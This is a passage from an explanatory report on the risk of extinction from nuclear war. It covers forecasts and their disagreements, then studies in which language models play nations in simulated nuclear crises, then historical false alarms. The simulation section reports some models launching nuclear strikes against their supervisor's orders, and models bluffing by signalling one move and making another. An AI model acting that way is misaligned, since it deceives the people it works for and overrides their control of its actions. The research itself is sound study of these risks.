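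Suppose there is a 20% chance that the war causes a winter as severe as the 150 Tg case, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a winter leaves nobody alive. The 20% is a guess that allows for the dispute over soot. The risk of extinction is then 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.0001, or 1 in 200,000. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Risk of extinction | High value | Risk of extinction | Spread |
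|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 10-fold |
| Severe winter, given war | 1% | 1 in 4,000,000 | 80% | 1 in 50,000 | 80-fold |
| No survivors, given such a winter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000-fold |

The result depends most, by a wide margin, on the chance that nobody survives. Vasco Grilo, a researcher who thinks the risk is tiny, uses a number close to the first of the two values here, and the median forecasts from a large tournament imply roughly the second, so neither is as extreme as it may look. The other inputs can increase less. For example, the central estimate would only quadruple even if war were certain.

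The inputs also depend on each other. An arms race would mean more soot and fewer safe refuges in a war, and the tension behind it would make war more likely. 80,000 Hours' careers profile *Nuclear weapons* reports that users of the prediction site Metaculus gave about a 10% chance that there would be more than 500,000 nuclear weapons by 2075. If the three inputs in such a world were 40%, 90% and 1 in 1,000, the risk of extinction would be about 1 in 2,800. If that world has a 10% chance and the earlier example applies otherwise, the overall risk is about 1 in 25,000, and nearly 90% of it comes from the world with the huge arsenals.

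### How likely is a nuclear war?

Most published estimates come from asking people. Others start from how rarely states have used nuclear weapons, or count past crises and guess how likely each was to end in war. 80,000 Hours collected the annual figures below.

| Estimate | Event | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey of security specialists, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2021 | Nuclear war | 1% |
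| Metaculus, 2024 | Detonation as an act of war | 0.9% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | A weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.5% |
| Good Judgment, 2018 | Detonation by a state that kills at least one person | 0.4% |
| Survey on global catastrophic risks, 2008 | Nuclear war that kills at least a million people | 0.4% |

The Johns Hopkins figure is from Martin Hellman, who used past crises to estimate a range of 0.1% to 10% a year. If the risk had been a steady 10% a year, the chance of no nuclear use in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 0.02%. At 1% it would be 44%, and at 0.1% it would be 92%. The record is therefore strong evidence against 10%, but it hardly helps distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Founders Pledge thinks selection effects are only a modest problem for this kind of reasoning, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could observe that a war had happened.

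80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20 to 50%, or about 0.2 to 0.7% a year. This is lower than several figures in the table because 80,000 Hours considers estimates above 1% a year somewhat too high.

Many of these wars would be far too small to cause a severe winter. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 nuclear experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier prediction contests. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and would roughly double their estimate of nuclear catastrophe if it did. They would triple their original estimate if Russia and the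 United States fought openly.

The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with an earlier estimate. In 2022, a different group of superforecasters estimated a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That disaster would kill at least 80 times as many people as the one in the later survey, and the extra five years don't easily explain the higher estimate. Opinion may have shifted, or the two groups may have differed, but medians that differ this much between surveys aren't accurate to within a factor of two.

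The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found much larger disagreements about specific crises. At three workshops in 2024, nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises set in 2029, each starting with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of escalation through five further thresholds, from 100 more deaths to a nuclear attack on a US state. In one crisis with China, their estimates for the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened every second, an attack on a US state would take about 11 seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

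Part of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of five steps. Giving each step a 10% chance yields 1 in 100,000, while giving each 1% yields 1 in 10 billion. But the participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. On average, each attributed 70 to 75% of the risk of an attack on a US state to a single path, yet between them they named at least five different paths for every crisis. Expertise made no difference to how likely participants thought escalation was.

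### Estimates of extinction

Oman, one of the 2007 climate modellers, estimated that if a nuclear war put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, the chance that nobody would survive would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He based this on the Toba eruption, which he considered the closest precedent. He thought human survival would depend on the southern hemisphere, because it would cool less, and he saw only a 1 to 5% chance that its climate would be materially worse than after Toba.

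He warned that the risk would be higher if a much milder winter had caused a population crash after Toba. Evidence from Lake Chala casts doubt on both the severe winter and the crash, so the eruption gives little reason to think his figure is too high or too low.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He based this figure on judgement rather than a model, and meant it to show only the right order of magnitude. In the discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, the commenter who thought most of the risk was indirect called Ord's figure too high.

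The 80,000 Hours profile puts the existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 and says that estimates range from 0.005% to 1%. The top of the range matches the median answer for extinction by 2100 in a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Some estimates in the profile's table fall outside the range. Two put the loss of long-term potential at 0.1% and 0.3% a year, but that loss can include damage well short of an existential catastrophe. Grilo's estimate is far below the range. The profile gives most weight to the forecasting tournament, but lowers the tournament's figures because the author thinks many participants overestimated nuclear winter.

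The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. Participants made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams, tried to persuade each other and revised them. The organisers paid for persuasive reasoning and, where they could check it, for accuracy. They asked about extinction or a human population below 5,000, rather than extinction alone.

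| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die: superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| More than 10% of people die: nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left: superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left: nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

The nuclear experts' figures come from only 13 people. They thought a catastrophe by 2100 was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and near-extinction more than seven times as likely. The organisers suggest that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one.

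Dividing the probability of extinction by 2100 by that of a catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people. This is about 2% for the superforecasters (the 1 in 50 in the worked example) and 7% for the experts. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any individual's view. Both are much higher than Oman's estimate. If a 150 Tg winter were certain this century, his upper figure would put the risk of extinction at 0.01%, which is still less than the superforecasters' 0.074% and a fifty-fifth of the experts' 0.55%. Expecting larger arsenals or additional weapons could explain the forecasters' higher figures, but the superforecasters' median forecast was for 13,500 warheads in 2040, hardly more than the 12,700 they expected in 2024. They may have had trouble choosing among very small numbers.

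### Grilo's much lower estimate

Grilo combined two estimates he had made in different ways and put the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 170 billion. That is roughly 1 in 2 billion over the rest of the century.

The lower estimate, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, is extrapolated from data on past wars. Most wars kill few people, but a handful kill millions. Statisticians can fit a curve to how often wars exceed each death toll, then extend it beyond the worst war on record to one that kills everyone. Grilo used records of combatants' deaths, including those from disease and hunger.

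Estimates of the chance of human extinction that are extrapolated from past wars depend heavily on how steeply the probability of a war falls as its death toll rises. The Second World War killed about a thirtieth of the world's population, so a war would have to be about thirty times as deadly to kill everyone. Suppose the chance of a war exceeding a given toll is inversely proportional to the toll raised to some power. A war thirty times as deadly as the Second World War would then be about a fifth as likely as one on that war's scale if the power were 0.5, 1 in 900 as likely if it were 2, and 1 in 24 million as likely if it were 5. There have been too few enormous wars to show how steeply the probability falls beyond them.

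Critics can also object that the curve is based on wars unlike a large nuclear war. Nearly all the deaths in the record came from wars in which armies had to reach the people they killed, and none of those wars dimmed the sun over countries that weren't fighting. Nuclear arsenals large enough to do that have existed for only about seventy years, and no state has used them. The record is good evidence that ordinary wars don't come close to causing extinction, but it can't show how a war with thousands of warheads would end. Grilo replies that the death tolls already include the indirect effects of war, and that the absence of any war close to extinction is itself evidence. This is a fair reply for disease and local famine, but not for nuclear winter, which no past war has caused.

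His higher estimate is about nuclear war specifically, and follows the same three steps as the worked example:

| Step | Grilo's value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| At least one nuclear detonation as an act of war, per year | 1.31% | Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050 |
| Too little food worldwide, given a detonation | 4.22% | Simulation of weapons used, cities hit and soot produced |
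| Extinction, given too little food | 1 in a million | Typical lifespan of a mammal species, a million years |
| All three multiplied | 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ | |

He fitted a distribution for the amount of soot to two estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 70, one based on the Los Alamos work and the other on Toon's. He then used the food models to calculate that it would take at least 84 Tg of soot to cause a global food shortage, assuming that people shared food evenly, wasted none at home and ate as much of the crops normally fed to animals as they could.

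The last step is the weak one. A species that typically lasts a million years has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an average year, but Grilo applies that figure to a year in which the world can't feed itself, which is far from average. He cites Rodriguez's arguments about scattered survivors, which support a low probability but not this specific one. Using Oman's range instead would raise the product to between 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

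He then took the geometric mean of his two estimates (the square root of their product), which is much closer to the smaller one. Someone who thought each method equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 47 times higher.

When the result is this small, an error in the model matters more than any of its inputs. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Grilo's approach is badly wrong and that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. That possibility adds 1 in 100 million to the annual risk, about 1,700 times his estimate of 1 in 170 billion. Grilo accepts that people should distrust models with such tiny results, but says that unknown factors could lower the risk as well as raise it. However, they could lower his estimate by at most 1 in 170 billion, and they could raise it by far more.

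### Comparison with AI

In the same tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, about five times their figure for nuclear war. AI experts gave 3%, compared with the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear war. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill over 10% of people, at 4% compared with 2.13%. Their medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would lead to extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war.

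Forecasters disagree even more about the risk from AI than about the risk from nuclear war. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of estimates from the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts ranged from about one in a million to 37% for AI-caused extinction by 2100.

The tournament's forecasts also predate ChatGPT, and AI has since progressed much faster than participants expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, a 2025 check on the tournament's early questions, notes that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

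Newer figures are higher if AI continues to advance quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, which already looks too cautious. In the rapid case, experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. The survey gave no separate figure for nuclear war and didn't ask about extinction.

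Grilo's estimates for AI and nuclear war are the furthest apart. He put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000 a year, which is low compared with these surveys but still about 1.7 million times his figure for nuclear war. He started from the risk implied by the same lifespan of mammal species and raised it by judgement. The exact ratio means little, but Grilo, Ord and the superforecasters all rank AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk.

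### What these probabilities are worth

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months, and there is no comparable record for forecasts several decades ahead. The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on its early questions would show whose views about distant risks to trust. After 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risks. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason to prefer medians, at least on ordinary questions.

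Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the wording of the question. In the organisers' surveys of the public, the median estimate of an existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the wording changed. Wording probably affects experts less, but many of them had seen the same few published estimates before giving their own.

The forecasts are most useful for showing where people disagree. Estimates of the annual chance of some nuclear war mostly fall within a factor of ten, and the record since 1945 rules out the highest. Estimates of the chance of extinction differ by factors of millions, mainly because people disagree about whether anyone would survive the worst nuclear winters. The food models and the number of separate refuges are better evidence about survival than the surveys. They suggest that the tournament experts' estimate of 0.55% is too high for present arsenals,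 but nobody has the evidence to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million.

Some of the published figures also measure different things. Oman and Grilo estimated the chance that everyone dies, the tournament counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 people left, and Ord included permanent collapse. In the worked example, a war has a 5% chance of causing a severe winter. If the survivors then had a 1% chance of never rebuilding, the risk of permanent collapse from a war would be 1 in 2,000, a hundred times the risk of extinction. The 1% is invented, and Rodriguez's work on recovery can't confirm it or rule it out.

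## Experiments with AI systems and people in simulated nuclear crises

If a government asks AI for advice during a nuclear crisis, the chance of war will depend partly on what the AI recommends. Researchers have no real cases to study, so they invent crises and have language models play the governments. A language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply. Other researchers have asked people, including members of parliament, how they would respond if an enemy let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

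### Eight nations and 27 actions

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated world of eight nations, all controlled by the same model. The nations were named after colours but resembled real countries, and some had conflicting goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from a list of 27 actions, ranging from messages and trade talks to cyberattacks and a nuclear strike. Another model then described the consequences, and this description was given to the nations before they chose again.

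All five models in the study showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the game began with no conflict. The nations tended to arm against each other, and rarely, one of them used nuclear weapons. Sudden jumps in escalation were hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

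*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other four models. It was the only one that had not gone through the usual training in which people rate a model's answers, so it is a poor guide to the models that companies sell. All five are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues warned that the details of the instructions they gave the models probably affected the results.

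### A tournament between three models

In February 2026, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported a more elaborate experiment in which models led two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

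On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls the signal, and separately chose an action. The signal and the action didn't have to match, so Payne could measure how often the models bluffed.

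Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced on 72 to 75% of turns, and Gemini did so on half. Claude's signals were reliable mainly when little was at stake. At the lower levels of the escalation ladder, 84% of its actions matched what it had announced, but from a nuclear demonstration up to a limited nuclear strike, 70% of its actions went further.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack on cities. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

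| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure probably overstates how often a weapon exploded. Payne counts every choice at or above "limited nuclear use" on his ladder, and two of the higher steps are threats against cities. Claude once explained that it had picked one of these threats because the threat stayed below actual nuclear use.

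GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive and successful when games had a deadline. Nine games had no deadline, though they stopped after 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached tactical nuclear use in every one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear strike just after Gemini had predicted that it would stick to conventional forces.

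Payne suspects that safety training rewarded GPT-5.2 for cautious answers, and that this gave it a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition. He can't test this without details of the training, which OpenAI has not released. He also can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story, because the games with deadlines had more desperate plots, including an expected first strike and a plan to overthrow the government. But he mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike story, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. This suggests the deadline had some effect of its own.

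Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was to return all their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of all choices. Nuclear threats rarely worked. After one side took any nuclear step, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

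### How the rules favoured escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. If nobody had won by the last turn, the side with more territory won. A concession widened the gap and gave territory to the opponent, and the two sides could not both gain from a compromise. Fighting wore down the armed forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. These rules make the absence of concessions much less surprising.

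One rule directly rewarded using nuclear weapons first. Until one side had used tactical nuclear weapons, threats against cities gained no more territory than a much milder nuclear threat. Some of the prompts also encouraged nuclear use. In the first-strike story, Payne told the models that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In the story about the overthrow of the government, he told them that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered".

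The game also included random accidents, to imitate misunderstandings and technical failures. Whenever a model took a nuclear step, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the computer would raise it by up to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. At 10% a turn, the chance of at least one accident over ten such turns is 65%. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

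Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, three steps below, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Real crises have accidents too, so these outcomes are still relevant, but Payne invented the accident rate, and a lower one would have produced fewer wars.

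The models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules don't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it might consider nuclear weapons. Claude used nuclear weapons on the fourth turn of its game against itself. But each pair of models met only six times, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

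### The same question asked many times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested single decisions instead of whole games, and on a much larger scale. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave 380,560 answers.

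About half the scenarios concern escalation. In these, the model has to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

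This seems to contradict Payne, who found nuclear use in nearly every game. Part of the explanation is that each game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include nuclear use. The rules of his game and tension that built up from turn to turn could explain much of the remaining gap.

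The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat when a second try would have produced milder advice. Gemini, the most consistent model on these prompts, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

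The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this variation may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

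Added wording had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues inserted sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These sentences raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models.

A fixed menu of options can distort models' answers. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and usually proposed a mixture, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The problem was worse for arms control, where the original menu offered only cooperation or refusal. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. When models could reject both options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate under certain conditions. The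 high rate of refusal may partly reflect the lack of a middle option.

### Changing the language and the instructions

Translating a prompt can also change a model's decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the final move of a board game in which only their side has nuclear weapons. A launch wins at once, the enemy cannot retaliate, and the prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. Each model played 30 times in each of four languages, in situations where its side was losing, level or already winning.

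Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the effect of Japanese most clearly:

| Situation | Launches with an English prompt | Launches with a Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% |

In the last of these situations, Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate also fell, from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. But it rose to 100% in French and Portuguese, so other languages don't always make a model more cautious. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

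Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English, even though it was already winning, and in 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. Without the instruction to reason carefully in English, the launch rate was 40%, so that instruction had a larger effect than most of the translations.

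When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and civilian lives. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing reflects more of the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and notes that Japanese has everyday compound words for people and objects that survived the bombs. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the French answers were also full of moral language and the translations, done by another Claude model, could have introduced differences.

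Elbaum and Panter used this sensitivity to reduce escalation. They repeated the version of Rivera's simulation that starts without a conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They then lowered the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, or added up to about 50 words to a 1,800-word prompt.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
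|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare. The unmodified model averaged 0.08 per nation in each simulation, or about six in total across eight nations and ten simulations. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence for this is weak, since they tested one small model and didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost. If a 50-word instruction can halve a model's escalation, a different one could probably increase it, and a government under pressure might prefer to use that instruction.

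### From simulated crises to real governments

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One answer to an expert's scenario | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Game with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs |

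The figures count different things, and Payne's include some threats. They are still good evidence that GPT-5.2's choices depend on the situation and the instructions, and that a safety test in one setting may be a poor guide to another. They don't establish whether the model is cautious or reckless. Tests that put the same question to several models, such as Jensen's, can also show which models are more inclined towards nuclear options.

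These experiments don't show what a government advised by AI would do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use, so officials would normally decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. They might ignore it, or they might come to rely on the model and approve its proposals with little thought, as Rivera and colleagues feared. Staff might ask the model the same question fifty times and study the range of answers, or act on the first answer if they were in a hurry. A military system would also have its own instructions, tools and secret documents, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it could behave differently from the models they tested.

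The experiments also provide little evidence about how AI compares with people. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Touchent gave their questions to human experts, and only models played in Payne's tournament. Jensen and colleagues cite one direct comparison, a simulated conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Human leaders have gone through many real crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, but they knew that they might die, a danger the models did not face.

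Newer models have since superseded all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in these studies, as well as GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. The experiments differ too much in design to show whether each generation is more restrained than the last. The instability appeared in models from many companies between 2024 and 2026, so it is more likely to persist than any particular percentage the studies reported, but its persistence also needs testing on current systems.

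### Whether automated threats are more credible

A government might also automate part of its nuclear forces to frighten an enemy. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked whether handing the launch decision to a computer would have the same effect.

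Researchers described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 to three groups of people in Britain. In the story, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people keep control of the decision to launch. In the other, AI launches automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

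Each member of the public read one of the threats, and each member of parliament (MP) read both. They then estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened, and said whether Britain should take part. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers.

| Group | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for intervening anyway |
|---|---|---|
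| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 percentage points lower |

Only the 2023 group clearly showed both effects. In that group, 20% strongly opposed intervening against the automated threat, compared with 10.9% against the ordinary one. Those participants had read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later versions because someone might be able to override a real system. Its removal may be why the effect on support was weaker in 2024.

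The result for MPs is harder to explain, because they were less willing to intervene even though they thought the automated threat no more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The sample was also small, so the difference of nine percentage points amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs. And because the MPs read both versions, they could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

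In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, the same two researchers write that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. This fairly summarizes the results from the 2023 group but overstates those from all three groups combined. Their warning that governments may be tempted to automate still has some support, since each group's results went in the expected direction on at least one measure.

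The temptation to automate comes with a danger of accidental launch. In the 2023 group, members of the public put the chance that Russia would launch by mistake more than 13 percentage points higher when the system was automated. The MPs' estimates did not change significantly with automation. If leaders elsewhere think as the MPs do, fear of accidents may deter them from building such a system less than one would hope.

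The experiments also removed the greatest obstacle to making such a threat, which is convincing the enemy that it is real. Participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order was in force. In a real crisis, a government could claim to have switched on an automatic system while keeping full control, and its enemy would know it might be bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that even a moderately believable claim would help, but they didn't test how quickly the effect would fade as doubt increased.

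## The record of false alarms and of AI in nuclear command

Simulated crises leave out the fear and confusion of real ones. Warning systems have several times given officers false alarms of an attack, and these cases are the closest thing to evidence of how people and machines perform together when the danger seems real.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Missiles launched from Soviet territory would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and those from submarines near the coast much less. Missile crews went to a higher state of readiness. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers contacted the stations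 that ran the warning satellites and radars, none of which had detected a launch, and established after about six minutes that there was no attack. The false warning came from a training scenario that had got into a computer connected to the live warning system.

A machine with authority to act on what those screens showed would have launched. Better detection wouldn't have helped, because a training attack is supposed to look real. The officers caught the error by checking a second source of information that it had not affected. Software could make the same check, so the case is a stronger argument against relying on one source than against automation.

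On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, because they would need the rest of the missiles' half-hour flight to respond. Petrov thought five missiles was suspiciously few, and the early-warning radars had not detected them, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security recount the incident in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024).

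Scharre and Depp take this as an example of the contextual understanding that machines often lack. That is true of the software of 1983 but less clear for today's. A simple rule requiring radar confirmation would have rejected the alarm. Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This reason came from outside the sensor data, but a current language model could easily produce it, since many people have written about Petrov. It could also be a bad reason, because an enemy might use a few missiles to try to kill the leadership before the main attack. Petrov himself was far from certain. He also could not have launched anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he told them.

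In the third case the sensors worked. On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea. Its path resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine, and a single missile might have been meant to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said afterwards he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable device for communicating with his commanders, for the first time. Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews.

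Russia had no other sign of an attack during the 1995 alarm, and specialists disagree about how dangerous the alarm was. AI might have helped most in this case. A system that combined radar tracks with launch notices could have identified the rocket at once if somebody had entered the notice.

### What the record leaves out

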